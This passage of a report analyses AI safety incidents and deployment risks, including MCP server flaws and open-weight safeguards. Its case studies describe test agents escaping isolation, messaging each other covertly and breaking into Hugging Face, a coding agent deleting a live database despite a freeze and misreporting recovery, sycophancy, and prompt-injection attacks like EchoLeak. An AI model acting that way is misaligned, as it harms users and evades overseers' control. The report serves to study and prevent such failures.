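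Wu and colleagues also sorted most of the mismatches by apparent cause and attributed 81.1% of these to oversight and 18.9% to malice. The first figure does not measure developers' incompetence, because fixed rules and a language model assigned the labels from the contents of the package. They state that a label such as "documentation error" describes the skill and not the developer's state of mind. Even an expert can leave a line out of a description when in a hurry. Their human checks covered the detection of capabilities but not the labels for intent.

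They estimate by the same method that 8.8% of the skills are malicious. Nobody ran those skills to confirm this, but if the estimate is even roughly right, a directory has two problems that need different remedies. Training might help authors who forget to declare a capability, but it may not help those who hide one on purpose, since they may already be experts.

### Popular servers and official ones

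These flaws also appear in software from large, experienced companies, which suggests that inexperience is not the main cause. Anthropic, which created MCP, publishes an MCP server for Git, the program developers use to track changes to their code. Huang and colleagues document two vulnerabilities in this server. In one, an attacker plants text that leads the agent to add a file from outside the project to the list of pending changes. When the agent later asks for a comparison of the changes, the server's reply includes the file's contents, which could be a password.

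They also cite an older flaw in a server that gives agents access to files. The server only checked whether a path began with the name of the permitted folder, so permission for a folder called "notes" would also have covered one called "notes-private". Anthropic's Claude Code once had the same type of flaw.

These cases show that expertise in AI doesn't prevent basic mistakes in handling files. They aren't enough to conclude that official servers are as unsafe as volunteers' servers, because researchers may examine well-known products more closely, and a company with a security team may repair a flaw sooner. To compare the two groups, somebody would have to test a random sample of each with the same effort.

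Widely deployed MCP servers can be vulnerable too. *No-Box Vulnerability Analysis* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) examined 177 tools from 20 such servers for browsing, workplace software and cloud services, and confirmed that 95 of the tools (54%) were vulnerable to prompt injection through outside content.

That share is not comparable with an attack success rate. Zhang and colleagues judged whether an attacker's text could reach the model through the tool in a way that makes an attack possible, not whether a particular model obeyed it. A tool that fetches web pages almost inevitably passes on text from strangers. Whether an attack then succeeds depends on the model and the harness, as the experiments with planted instructions showed.

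Automated analysis of the tools' public descriptions alone identified 94 of the 95 vulnerable tools, at an average cost of $1.65 per server. The method deliberately errs toward false alarms, so someone still has to check what it flags. But a small company could afford to find out which of its tools bring in untrusted text without first hiring a specialist.

### What developers say about safety

For *AI Safety in the Eyes of the Downstream Developer*, Gao, Zahedi and colleagues (2025) interviewed 16 people who build software on existing models, then surveyed 86 others through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research.

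The survey excluded people who had never built AI-based software. Of the remaining respondents, 47% had one or two years of experience with deep learning, the technique behind modern AI models, and 15% had more than five. Around 71% described projects that process language, and about 9% described systems whose failure could kill someone or cause major damage to property or the environment.

Of the developers surveyed, 97% rated the content of their fine-tuning data very or extremely important, and 87% said the same of the model's reliability. People who take a survey about safety are unlikely to call it unimportant, so these figures are better evidence that developers are aware of safety than that they act on it.

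Their reported practices were less uniform. For concerns about how the model behaves, 83% said they test for safety regularly or as a priority. The interviews show that developers who would all give this kind of survey answer can test in very different ways. One developer's team picked some questions at random and checked whether the model gave safe answers. Others built their own test sets, had a second model grade the answers or sent doubtful cases to a person.

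Only 5 of the 16 interviewees mentioned studying information about a model's safety or robustness, and 3 mentioned examining the contents of a dataset. The interviews were open conversations, so others may have done these things without mentioning them. Half described relying on other companies to follow good safety practice, but a developer who fine-tunes a model can't rely on its provider's tests. Gao and colleagues asked whether developers worry about what is in their training data, not whether they know that harmless data can weaken refusals, so the survey can't confirm Fraser and colleagues' suspicion that most developers don't know this.

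Respondents also said whether they agreed that each of eleven listed difficulties was a problem. The table gives the results for seven of them.

| Difficulty | Agree | Strongly agree | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models are hard to interpret | 52% | 35% | 87% |
| Gaps in technical knowledge | 48% | 38% | 86% |
| Too few benchmarks and measures of safety | 59% | 26% | 85% |
| Poor documentation | 37% | 47% | 84% |
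| Too few staff | 33% | 50% | 83% |
| Too little money or time | 40% | 35% | 75% |
| Safety measures make the product perform worse | 42% | 22% | 64% |

These answers are equally consistent with a lack of expertise among developers and with several other explanations. Half of the respondents strongly agreed that they have too few staff, compared with 38% for gaps in knowledge. The list of complaints was also drawn from earlier interviews with developers, so it contained plausible complaints that are easy to agree with. With 86 respondents, a difference of two or three percentage points between rows is too small to be meaningful.

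The obstacles also differ in who could remove them. Training could fill gaps in a developer's knowledge. Poor documentation of a model is mostly up to its provider to fix, since even an expert has to guess when building on a badly documented model. An interviewee at a small company blamed its limited budget. Another could consult experts and stopped work whenever the legal or compliance team said no, which a company without such teams can't do.

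Developers may also prioritize the wrong risks. Respondents gave their lowest importance score to users relying on a product too much or using it for something it wasn't meant to do, but Gao and colleagues found this problem in 30.9% of 874 incidents in a public database. The comparison is loose, because the database includes products that few of the respondents build, such as self-driving cars. Still, it suggests that a developer can know a lot about models and misjudge how people will use them.

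### Is inexperience the cause?

The evidence is clearly against inexperience as the only cause. Besides the flaws in Anthropic's own software, Zhou and colleagues cite an earlier study of 100 providers of OAuth logins on the ordinary web, which found that 97 left at least one known threat unaddressed. Running logins is part of these providers' work, so a flaw in an OAuth system is weak evidence that a beginner built it.

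The same study allows a rough comparison for one flaw. Researchers could get around PKCE at 43% of the providers that supported it, while 68% of the MCP servers let a program skip or weaken it. The higher rate could be due to less experienced developers, but the two studies also used different methods and samples, and the rules for MCP were much newer. The first version of those rules, from November 2024, didn't require any authentication, so a developer could have followed it and built a server without a login. A revision in March 2025 adopted OAuth, and two more that year changed the details.

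Zhou and colleagues suspect that many developers did only what was needed to make programs connect and left out the security checks. Beginners might do this because they don't know the checks are needed, and experts might do it to meet a deadline.

Padilla mostly blames default settings. MCP began as a way to connect programs on one computer, where the operating system already restricts outside access. According to Padilla, the usual starter command now produces a web server with no authentication unless the developer adds it. The databases Elasticsearch and Redis once shipped with similar defaults, and many of their users also left data open to the internet. Padilla wants MCP's development tools to require authentication unless the developer deliberately turns it off.

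This explanation is plausible, but Padilla inferred it from how the tools work and didn't compare servers built with different defaults. Expertise could also still matter a lot. A developer who understands web security will notice that the starter command leaves the server open, while a beginner may not. With a safe default, both would end up with a server that requires a login. If so, expertise matters most where the tools are poorly designed, and better tools would remove much of the beginner's disadvantage.

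Most of the flaws that these scans confirmed call for ordinary security skills, which many developers without a background in AI have. A specialist in AI safety may know how to test refusals but not how to check a return address or a file path. Expertise in AI matters more for the problems that fine-tuning and retrieval cause, which scans of servers don't cover.

Inexperienced developers probably make more of these mistakes than experienced ones. The scans and the survey didn't measure how many more, because none of them compared beginners with experts doing the same work.

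### What a direct test would need

The easiest test would use public records. The repositories that Sun and colleagues scanned usually show who wrote the code and when, so researchers could estimate each author's experience from earlier projects, then compare the flaws in code by experienced and inexperienced authors. They would have to match servers by age, purpose and number of tools, because experts may take on larger projects that have more places for a flaw. The test would also miss private code, which may include much of the work that companies do with professional security teams.

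An experiment in which beginners and experts build the same server could also separate experience from default settings. Researchers would randomly give half of each group a starter kit that requires a login and the other half one that doesn't. The testers who attack the servers shouldn't know who built which. If p is the share of servers with a serious flaw, the effect of inexperience under each default is:

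open default: E_open = p(beginner, open) − p(expert, open)

login by default: E_login = p(beginner, login) − p(expert, login)

If both effects were close to zero, inexperience would not be the problem. If only E_open were large, safer defaults would protect beginners about as well as training would. If both were large, beginners would need help that a starter kit can't provide, such as a specialist's review. Researchers would also have to recruit web security experts and AI safety experts as separate groups, since the two may make different mistakes.

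By a standard calculation, such a study would need about 80 developers in each group to detect a difference between flaw rates of 40% and 20%, or 320 for the simplest version with four groups. Recruitment could be the hardest part. Gao and colleagues contacted 667 users of the model-sharing site Hugging Face to get 13 one-hour interviews, and building a server would take each participant much longer than an hour.

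## Reported accidents and attacks at each layer

Incident reports start with something that went wrong, or that a researcher made go wrong, and trace the cause. A scan, by contrast, can find an unlocked server without showing whether anyone misused it. The most detailed incident reports come from the companies involved, because they have the logs. These companies also have reputations to protect, so it helps to compare their accounts with any from victims and journalists.

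### One question for each case

To assign an incident to a layer, one can ask whether changing only the model, or only the application, would have prevented it. If a clinic's notes tool omits an allergy because its search missed the letter that mentioned it, a different model wouldn't have helped, so the incident belongs to the application layer.

The question needs two limits. The change must have been possible at the time, since a model that never errs would prevent almost any accident or attack. The product must also still do its job after the change, or switching it off would always be the answer. Even with these limits, some cases have two correct answers, because a change at either layer would have been enough.

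Repairs are often the best evidence of what caused a problem. If a company changes one thing and the problem stops, that change was probably enough to fix it, but if the company changes several things at once, outsiders can't tell which of them made the difference.

### An update that made ChatGPT flatter its users

On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began releasing a new version of GPT-4o, a model behind ChatGPT. The new version was sycophantic, meaning that its answers favoured pleasing users over giving good advice. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), it endorsed users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

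OpenAI traces the problem to training. In reinforcement learning, a model writes answers, receives a score for each, and becomes more likely to write answers like those that scored well. The score combines several signals, such as whether the answer is correct and safe. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. In OpenAI's early assessment, this and other changes had each looked beneficial, but together they weakened the main signal, which had limited flattery.

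A simplified version with invented numbers shows how this can happen. Let p be the main signal's rating of an answer, u the users' rating, and w the weight on the users' rating:

R = (1 − w)p + wu

Suppose an honest answer has p = 0.9 and u = 0.4, and a flattering one has p = 0.6 and u = 0.9. With w at 0.1, the honest answer scores 0.85 and the flattering one 0.63. With w at 0.5, the honest answer scores 0.65 and the flattering one 0.75. The flattering answer scores higher once w exceeds 0.375. Nothing malfunctions on either side of that point, and a company that checks only whether users like the new answers will see an improvement.

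OpenAI's checks had a similar gap, as it had no launch test for sycophancy. The update did well in automated tests, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI released the update based on the test results and user feedback. It later called this the wrong decision.

Late on Sunday 27 April, OpenAI changed ChatGPT's system prompt, which it says mitigated much of the harm. On Monday it began restoring the previous model, which took about 24 hours. The update was a fairly clear model-layer accident, because OpenAI still thought it necessary to replace the model even though this change to the application had helped.

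A competing explanation is that the system prompt caused the flattery. Fortune (2025) reported that a hacker known as Pliny the Liberator claimed to have extracted the prompt during the episode and compared it with the one used after the rollback. He found differences that could have caused it. But OpenAI had rewritten the prompt on Sunday night to fix the problem, so at least some of those differences may have been part of the fix. The old prompt could still have made the problem worse.

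OpenAI gives no count of people harmed. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* put ChatGPT's audience at 500 million people a week, though they didn't all use this model. The rollback reached everyone who had received the update, and none of them had to install anything. OpenAI has since added tests for sycophancy and says it will block a launch over behaviour problems, even when the user statistics look good.

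### Test agents that broke into another company

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing got past the controls meant to isolate them and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, the model-sharing site. This was an accident by the definitions used here, because no person directed or wanted it, though to Hugging Face it was an attack like any other.

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes a test of how well models can exploit flaws in software. In each task, the agent must retrieve a hidden piece of text, called a flag, by exploiting a particular program. OpenAI wanted to measure the models' full ability, so it left out many of the safeguards that its customers' products have. The agents behind most of the intrusion ran on a research model that OpenAI never intended to release.

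The test itself contributed to the break-in. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and some may have had no known solution. The agents were supposed to work separately but found ways to leave one another messages, and 93% of the tasks they discussed came from those 198. Instead of giving up, some agents looked for answers on other companies' systems. Many already had the flag by then, but they had concluded from a public description of the test that the grader would also check how they had obtained it. OpenAI's version of the grader didn't check this, so much of the break-in couldn't have improved their scores.

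Training probably contributed too. OpenAI reviewed a training run used to make the research model and found that agents increasingly searched for hidden files and grading code, and that training had rewarded this. Unauthorised messages between agents also became more common during training.

Changing only the model would quite possibly have prevented the break-in. Earlier models had tried the same tasks, and by late July OpenAI had found no other intrusion of similar severity. Some agents running in July also saw what the others were doing and declined to join, so the set-up didn't make the behaviour inevitable.

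But changing only the software around the model might have worked as well. After the incident, OpenAI built a test of how readily a model compromises infrastructure during such tasks. Running the model with ChatGPT's normal harness and system prompt could reduce this tendency more than a hundredfold. OpenAI also says its system for monitoring models' written reasoning, which was not running on the original tests, would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. According to CyberScoop's *OpenAI*, the company concluded that the incident was as much a failure of alignment (training a model to behave as intended) as of security.

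A hundredfold reduction is large, but it isn't the same as prevention. If each run has an independent probability p of ending in a break-in, the probability of at least one in n runs is:

P = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If the chance of a break-in on each run falls from 10% to 0.1%, the chance of at least one break-in over 1,000 independent runs is still about 63%. A company that runs this many tests therefore needs both a better-behaved model and a more secure environment. These figures are hypothetical, and the July runs were not independent, because agents passed discoveries to one another.

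Hugging Face announced the intrusion in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), five days before OpenAI acknowledged its part. The intruder had reached some internal datasets and several credentials. Hugging Face found no evidence of tampering with the public models and datasets that its users download. It fixed the weaknesses, rebuilt the affected machines and replaced the credentials. When its staff tried to analyse the attack with commercial models, the providers' safeguards blocked their legitimate requests because the logs were full of real attack commands. This is an example of the missing-context problem that Narayanan and Kapoor describe. The staff used an open-weight model on their own machines instead.

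OpenAI withdrew the research model and tightened the isolation of its tests. It now requires monitoring whenever its more capable models use tools in training or evaluation, and it is training models to stop safely when a task is impossible. These changes protect only against OpenAI's own models, while Hugging Face's repairs should stop anyone who tries the same way in. That wider protection matters because OpenAI expects other companies' models, including open-weight ones, to reach comparable abilities soon.

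OpenAI could have acted earlier, but the relevant information did not reach the right people. In late May, an internal team saw agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet, but the people who led the response to a related outage in early July didn't know how significant this was. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes several such signs that the company missed or failed to act on.

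### Copying a model by questioning it

A competitor can copy some of a model's abilities by collecting its answers and training another model on them. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accuses three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of doing this to Claude. Anthropic says they used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to generate more than 16 million exchanges, in breach of its terms of service. Fortune (2026) reported the claim as an allegation.

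By Anthropic's figures, MiniMax was responsible for nearly four fifths of the exchanges, and DeepSeek, perhaps the best known of the three, for about 1%. Accounts averaged roughly 670 exchanges each, which wouldn't necessarily look strange for a busy programmer. Individual requests could look ordinary too, such as Anthropic's example of a prompt that asks Claude to act as an expert data analyst and explain its reasoning fully. Anthropic says the campaigns stood out because coordinated accounts sent tens of thousands of similar requests, all aimed at the same narrow ability.

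Anthropic attributes the campaigns to the three companies "with high confidence", based on internet addresses, details attached to the requests and, in some cases, reports from other firms. It says it traced some accounts to particular researchers. Outsiders would need the underlying records to check the attribution. Anthropic also has a stake in the matter, because the accused companies are its competitors and it uses the episode to argue for restrictions on chip exports, which it already supported. The number of exchanges doesn't measure how much the other companies' models improved.

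The case fits the model layer because the target was the model itself, and because the accounts reached Claude directly or through cloud platforms, where no customer building on Claude could have stopped them. Changing the weights alone would probably not have been enough either, since answers good enough to sell can usually also be used to train another model. Most available remedies concern access, which a provider controls when it hosts its own model. Anthropic says it has tightened account verification and built systems to detect coordinated use, and that it is working on ways to make Claude's answers less useful for copying.

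These measures can only limit future copying, because Anthropic can't take back answers that others have already collected. They may not limit it for long. Anthropic says that resellers replace banned accounts with new ones, and that MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to a new Claude model within 24 hours of the model's release.

This kind of attack is unusual because the main victim is the provider and the model works normally throughout. A backdoor like the ones Souly and colleagues planted would be more typical, but a provider may never discover it and so never report it.

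### The deleted database

In July 2025, the entrepreneur Jason Lemkin was building software with Replit's coding agent. The agent deleted his live database even though he had declared a code freeze, an instruction to change nothing. It then told him that a rollback to an earlier state wouldn't work, but Fortune (2025) reports that he recovered the data manually.

The freeze was an instruction in text, and although a different model might have obeyed it, any current model will sometimes fail to follow such instructions. An agent can't delete a database it has no access to, which is why professional programmers normally try out changes on a separate copy. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, accepted that an agent working on development should never have been able to delete production data, meaning the live product's data. Replit began separating development and production databases automatically,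 improved its rollback system and started work on a mode in which the agent can discuss plans without changing anything.

The application change is the more dependable of the two, so this was mainly an application-layer accident. The model's false statement about the rollback was a second error, and it is harder to assign to one layer. According to The Stack, Masad said that backups existed and that a user could restore a whole project with one click. The false statement therefore made a recoverable mistake look like a catastrophe. A clearly visible restore button would have helped, and so would a model that checked before it answered.

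Replit's fix covers only its own customers, so other companies with similar tools have to make their own fixes. Automatic separation is also the kind of safe default that Padilla recommends for MCP servers.

### A teddy bear with a choice of models

Application developers can also give a model to people it wasn't meant for. Murray, Cross and colleagues (2025) tested four AI toys for *Trouble in Toyland 2025*, a report for the consumer group U.S. PIRG Education Fund. They note that such toys are marketed for ages 3 to 12 but mostly use the same technology as chatbots for adults. Companies such as OpenAI, they add, don't recommend those chatbots for children. Kumma, a teddy bear made by FoloToy in Singapore, had the worst results.

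The Kumma teddy bear ran on GPT-4o by default but let customers choose another model. Landymore reports in *OpenAI Restores GPT Access for Teddy Bear That Recommended Pills and Knives* that with GPT-4o, the bear explained sexual fetishes in detail after persistent but simple prompting. With a Mistral model, it told testers where to find knives and pills and how to light a match.

The bear therefore failed with models from two unrelated providers, although in different ways, which suggests the fault was in the application. A model that explains a fetish to an adult who asks hasn't necessarily failed. The model can't detect who is holding the bear, but FoloToy knew it was selling to children. It could have included that in the model's instructions, restricted the topics and checked every reply before the bear spoke it.

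In mid-November 2025, OpenAI suspended FoloToy for violating its policies, which forbid uses that endanger or sexualise minors. OPB's *consumer and child advocacy groups warn against AI toys* (2025) includes OpenAI's statement. A suspension affects every product that a developer has built on the provider's models, but it doesn't repair any of them, and a developer with a second supplier can keep operating. FoloToy voluntarily stopped selling the bear temporarily.

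FoloToy put its toys back on sale after what it called a full week of review and testing. It said it had strengthened its content filters and added safety rules through its cloud system, which would let it update bears that children already owned. Landymore found that customers could now choose GPT-5.1, a newer OpenAI model, but neither company confirmed to him that OpenAI had lifted the suspension. By December, PIRG reported that Kumma no longer taught children to light matches or talked about fetishes, according to *Chatbot-powered toys rebuked for discussing sexual, dangerous topics with kids*.

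FoloToy changed the model and its own safeguards at about the same time, so the successful retest doesn't show which change worked. A more cautious model may have been enough for these questions. But a model meant for adults needs to discuss many subjects that a toy should avoid, so relying on the model alone would be a poor plan for future toys.

### An email that nobody had to click

Microsoft 365 Copilot is an assistant that answers employees' questions from their company's emails and files. In January 2025, researchers at Aim Labs told Microsoft about a flaw they named EchoLeak. An attacker could send an employee an email containing hidden instructions for Copilot. If Copilot later retrieved the email while answering a question, the instructions could make it send confidential information to the attacker without the employee clicking on anything.

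*EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral) describes how the attack combined several weaknesses and got past both a Microsoft filter meant to recognise prompt injection and a safeguard that removes suspicious links. According to Willison (2025), a dozen other products had already had flaws of this type. He sees the same three ingredients in all of them: the system can read private data, read text from strangers, and send information out.

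Copilot can hardly do its job without private data, and it would be much less useful if it ignored all outside email. The third ingredient, the ability to send data out, is the easiest to remove. If the application can't send anything to an unknown address, an attacker whose injection succeeds may still spoil an answer but can't steal a file. A model that always ignored planted instructions would also have prevented the theft, but the experiments with planted instructions suggest that developers can't count on having such a model, so EchoLeak belongs with the application attacks.

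Microsoft finished the patch in May 2025, about four months after the researchers reported the flaw, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft 365 Copilot*. All customers received it without having to do anything. The Hacker News' *Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Exposes Microsoft 365 Copilot Data Without User Interaction* adds that there was no evidence of malicious use.

Companies that train leading models have made comparable mistakes in their own products. In January 2026, the security company Miggo described an attack on Google's Gemini that used a calendar invitation with instructions in its description. When the user later asked about their schedule, Gemini could copy details of private meetings into a new event that the attacker could read. In March 2026, Oasis Security reported flaws in Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service. A link could open a new conversation with hidden instructions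 already in the message box, and those instructions could make Claude send information from earlier conversations to the attacker's account. Google and Anthropic could in principle have changed their models, the software around them, or both.

### A consulting firm's database

Some attacks on AI products don't involve the model. In March 2026, the security start-up CodeWall announced that its automated testing agent had broken into Lilli, the AI platform that the consulting firm McKinsey built for its staff. Part of the platform accepted requests without a login, and one of these requests passed a user's input into a database command, a flaw much like the one in the search server that Padilla tested. CodeWall said this gave it access to tens of millions of chat messages.

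It also said it could have changed Lilli's system prompts, which were in the same database. An attacker who did that could have altered the advice given to thousands of consultants without changing the model or the program code.

This is the clearest application-layer attack of the cases here because no change to the model would have kept CodeWall out. McKinsey repaired the platform, and nobody else needed the repair because the software was McKinsey's own. McKinsey said its investigation found no evidence that anyone had accessed confidential client information. CodeWall's claim was about what an intruder could reach, so both statements may be true. CodeWall also sells security testing, so it benefits from the publicity that a famous client list brings.

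### Grok's posts in July 2025

Grok is a chatbot made by xAI that replies to people on the social network X. In July 2025, it posted antisemitic remarks and praised Hitler. In a public apology, xAI blamed a change to the software that feeds the bot its instructions and said the underlying model was not the cause. For about 16 hours, the instructions had encouraged Grok to be blunt, to match the tone of the posts it was answering, and not to worry about giving offence. xAI removed those instructions.

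If that account is complete, a change to the application alone caused the posts, and the case is an application-layer accident. But many models would presumably refuse to praise Hitler even when told to be blunt. The instructions didn't ask for antisemitism, so the posts also depended on how xAI had trained the model. Users who provoked the bot on purpose may have contributed too, which would make some of the posts the result of attacks.

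The case therefore involves both layers. The harmful instructions came from the application, and the model followed them too readily. One could test how much the model contributed by giving several models the same instructions and posts. If only Grok produced such replies, its training would deserve much of the blame. xAI made both the model and the application, so it could have run this comparison, but it also had a reason to prefer blaming the instructions, since fixing them required only deleting a few lines.

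### What incident reports leave out

None of these cases reveals how common such incidents are. A rate needs a denominator, such as the number of applications or conversations in which the same thing could have happened, and incident reports rarely provide one. They are also a biased sample, because somebody has to notice an incident and then decide to publish it. If N incidents occur, a share d gets noticed, and a share r of those becomes public, the number on record is:

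N_public = N × d × r

Suppose small companies have 1,000 accidents in a year, notice 20% of them and publish 1% of those. Two become public. If large model providers have 10 accidents, notice 90% and publish half of those, four or five become public. Large providers would then appear to have more accidents, when they actually have a hundredth as many. The real record may well be distorted in this direction, because famous products attract the most scrutiny. The many expert companies among these cases therefore don't show that experts make more mistakes than beginners.

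A demonstration that an attack works is not evidence that a criminal has used it. Researchers found and reported EchoLeak and the Gemini and Claude.ai flaws. When a company then says it has seen no malicious use, how reliable that statement is depends on how much the company logged and how thoroughly it looked. Victims may not notice a theft, because copying data leaves the original in place.

Early reports can be wrong about the layer. On 16 July 2026, Hugging Face didn't know which model had attacked it and suggested either a jailbroken hosted model or an unrestricted open-weight one. Neither was correct, and on 21 July OpenAI (2026) revealed that its own models were responsible. It called the most capable one a "pre-release model", then said a week later that it was a research prototype it had never planned to release. Anyone who classified the incident from the first report would have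 recorded an attack by an unknown adversary.

Incident databases can preserve such errors. The OECD's entry *Replit AI Coding Tool Deletes Live Production Database and Fakes Data* (2025) refers to "permanent data loss", although Lemkin recovered his data. The entry's summary is labelled as AI-generated, and the OECD warns that the database's contents don't represent its official views. A researcher who used such entries to count incidents by severity would overstate how severe this one was.

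Outside investigators can correct a company's account of an incident, but the company may decide what they examine. OpenAI asked two research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, to analyse the Hugging Face incident. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI asked them to look only at the events of 7 to 13 July. That period includes the break-in but leaves out the warning signs in May and the week after 13 July, when agents gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's own research clusters. The public depends mainly on OpenAI for information about those periods.

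### The cases side by side

The second column lists the change that would most likely have prevented each incident. These are judgments about what would have happened, and they are most certain for the GPT-4o update and Lilli.

| Case | Change that would have prevented it | Reported damage | Who repaired it | Reach of the repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o update, April 2025 | Model | Flattering and sometimes risky answers; no count of people harmed | OpenAI | Everyone who had received the update |
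| Break-in at Hugging Face, July 2026 | Probably either the model or the test set-up | Access to some private data and credentials | OpenAI and Hugging Face | Each company's own systems |
| Copying of Claude, 2026 (Anthropic's claim) | Provider's control of access to the model | More than 16 million exchanges | Anthropic, in part | Future copying only |
| Replit agent, July 2025 | Application; possibly a more obedient model | One live database, later recovered | Replit | Replit's customers |
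| Kumma teddy bear, November 2025 | Application; possibly a more cautious model | Sexual and dangerous answers to testers | FoloToy, after OpenAI suspended it | FoloToy's toys |
| EchoLeak, 2025 | Application | No known theft | Microsoft | All Copilot customers |
| Gemini calendar flaw, 2026 | Application | Demonstration by researchers | Google | Gemini users |
| Claude.ai flaws, 2026 | Application | Demonstration by researchers | Anthropic | Claude.ai users |
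| McKinsey's Lilli, 2026 | Application | Access by a security company; no evidence of access to client information, according to McKinsey | McKinsey | McKinsey only |
| Grok's posts, July 2025 | Application, according to xAI; possibly also the model | Antisemitic posts in public | xAI | Grok on X |

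## What changes when model weights are public

OpenAI could replace the flattering version of GPT-4o for everyone in about a day, and it could cut off the company that made the Kumma bear, because customers reached its models through servers it controlled. A provider that publishes a model's weights can neither replace the copies people download nor cut off the people using them. Anyone with a copy can inspect it, change it and keep using it indefinitely.

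### One notes tool on two kinds of model

The notes company could offer its tool in two versions with the same search, instructions and permissions. One sends each request to a closed model on its provider's servers. The other runs downloaded weights on a computer in the clinic. The table shows who performs five safeguards in each version, and what a commercial host could restore if it ran the open-weight model for the clinic.

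| Safeguard | Closed model on the provider's servers | Downloaded weights in the clinic | What a commercial host of open weights can restore |
|---|---|---|---|
| Account checks | The provider checks its customers; the notes company checks the doctors | The clinic or the notes company checks the doctors; nobody checks who downloads the weights elsewhere | Checks on its own customers |
| Filters | The provider usually supplies some; the notes company can add more | The clinic or the notes company must choose, install and test them | Standard filters for everyone it serves |
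| Misuse monitoring | The provider sees all of an account's requests; the notes company sees its own tool's logs | Only the clinic, or the notes company if the clinic lets it | Monitoring of all requests on its servers |
| Correction of a faulty model | The provider replaces the model | The provider can publish new weights, but the clinic must install them | Replacement for all its customers at once |
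| Withdrawal of access | The provider can suspend a customer or retire the model | Nobody can withdraw the copy; the provider can only try to stop new downloads | Suspension of a customer, who can still download the weights |

Partnership on AI's *Guidance for Safe Foundation Model Deployment* (2023) recommends that hosts that run models monitor use directly and enforce their terms of service. The guidance is voluntary and comes from a coalition that includes companies and civil society groups. It says direct monitoring and enforcement may be impossible for hosts that only offer downloads. These hosts can still remove a model built to do harm, which makes the model harder to find.

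The provider of an open-weight model doesn't normally see how people use it, even when the model runs on a commercial server. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani et al., 2024) points out that companies specialising in model hosting at least know which models their customers run, so a provider could arrange some monitoring with them. A cloud company that rents out an empty machine may not know that a customer is running a language model on it.

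Commercial hosts are therefore more useful against accidents than against deliberate misuse. A clinic can choose a host that supplies filters and prompt corrections, but a criminal can avoid these by using a different host or a private computer. The disadvantage for the clinic is that it has to send its patients' records to the host.

Running the weights locally has safety advantages too. A clinic with its own copy would not have received an update like the one that made GPT-4o flattering unless it had chosen to install it. It also doesn't have to rewrite its software in a hurry when a provider switches off an old model. When commercial models refused to analyse the attack on Hugging Face, the company's staff could use an open-weight model on their own machines.

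Providers often try to keep some control through a licence that forbids harmful uses. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025), a report for the Brussels think tank Centre for Future Generations, gives the example of Meta, whose licence prohibited military use. Chinese military researchers allegedly used its models anyway. A licence can give the provider grounds to sue somebody it has identified, but it doesn't stop anyone from running the model.

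### Whether built-in safeguards survive

Someone who downloads a model can fine-tune it to remove its refusals, and even fine-tuning for a harmless purpose can weaken them. A provider considering an open release therefore needs to know what the model could do without its refusals. Partnership on AI recommends that providers test this before release by fine-tuning the model to behave as badly as possible.

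OpenAI did such a test before it released gpt-oss, its open-weight model family, in August 2025. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025) describes how the company's researchers trained gpt-oss to be as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity, the two fields where they were most concerned about misuse. They then compared the resulting models with other open and closed models on tests of dangerous capabilities.

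The modified gpt-oss performed worse than o3, a closed OpenAI model that the company had rated below its "High" risk level in both fields. It may have been slightly more capable in biology than other open-weight models, but it didn't substantially advance the state of the art. OpenAI says these results contributed to its decision to release the weights.

The study assumed that an adversary could overcome the model's refusals, so its reassuring result depends on the model's limited abilities and is no evidence that its safeguards work. OpenAI's researchers had more expertise and computing power than most adversaries, so the test was fairly demanding. However, people can combine a released model with better tools and training methods for years, and the provider can't withdraw it if an early risk estimate proves too low. OpenAI also had an interest in finding that it could release the model.

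Another approach is to keep dangerous knowledge out of the model during training. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), researchers filtered text related to biological threats out of the training data and trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch. They then tried to restore the missing knowledge by training the models on up to 300 million tokens (words or parts of words) of relevant text. The filtered models resisted this for up to 10,000 training steps, more than ten times as long as models with existing safeguards added after the main training. Filtering didn't noticeably reduce the filtered models' unrelated abilities.

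This is much better evidence of durability than a high refusal rate, because the researchers tested the safeguard against people who had the weights. But the filtered models could still use dangerous information in the text they received, for example from a search tool. An application that retrieves such information can undo some of the benefit of filtering without changing the weights.

Filtering also works only for knowledge that a provider can separate from what honest users need. A provider could leave out papers on a particular virus, but it couldn't remove the ability to write a phishing email without removing the ability to write an ordinary one. The experiment doesn't show whether filtering works as well in models hundreds of times larger, which may be able to infer missing facts from related ones.

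Recent safety comparisons don't fill this gap. In everyday tasks run in five harnesses, for example, the open-weight DeepSeek V4 Pro had more safety failures than the closed GPT-6 Astra. That result matters to a developer choosing a model to use unchanged. But the tests didn't include attempts to remove either model's safeguards, so they can't show which safeguards would last once the weights were public.

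### Models open to anyone on the internet

A clinic that runs its own model also has to protect the server it runs on. Many people use Ollama, a free program for running open-weight models, which has no built-in login. When installed directly on a computer, it normally accepts requests only from that computer. The standard setup for its Docker version accepts requests from other machines, and many online tutorials tell users to change the direct installation to do the same. Without a firewall, the server may then be open to the whole internet.

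In *Ollama in the Wild*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2026) searched for such servers every day for a year, starting in February 2025. They contacted the port that Ollama normally uses on every address in IPv4, the older but still common system of internet addresses, and recorded which ones answered as Ollama would. The scan failed on three days, leaving 362 days of data.

The number of exposed addresses grew 53.3%, from 10,473 on the first day to 16,059 on the last. The count peaked at 16,821 in April 2025 and dropped to about 11,500 in July. Over the year, the researchers saw 152,137 different addresses, of which 26.4% appeared on only one day and 10.3% appeared on at least 90. An internet address can pass from one machine to another, so the total isn't a count of machines.

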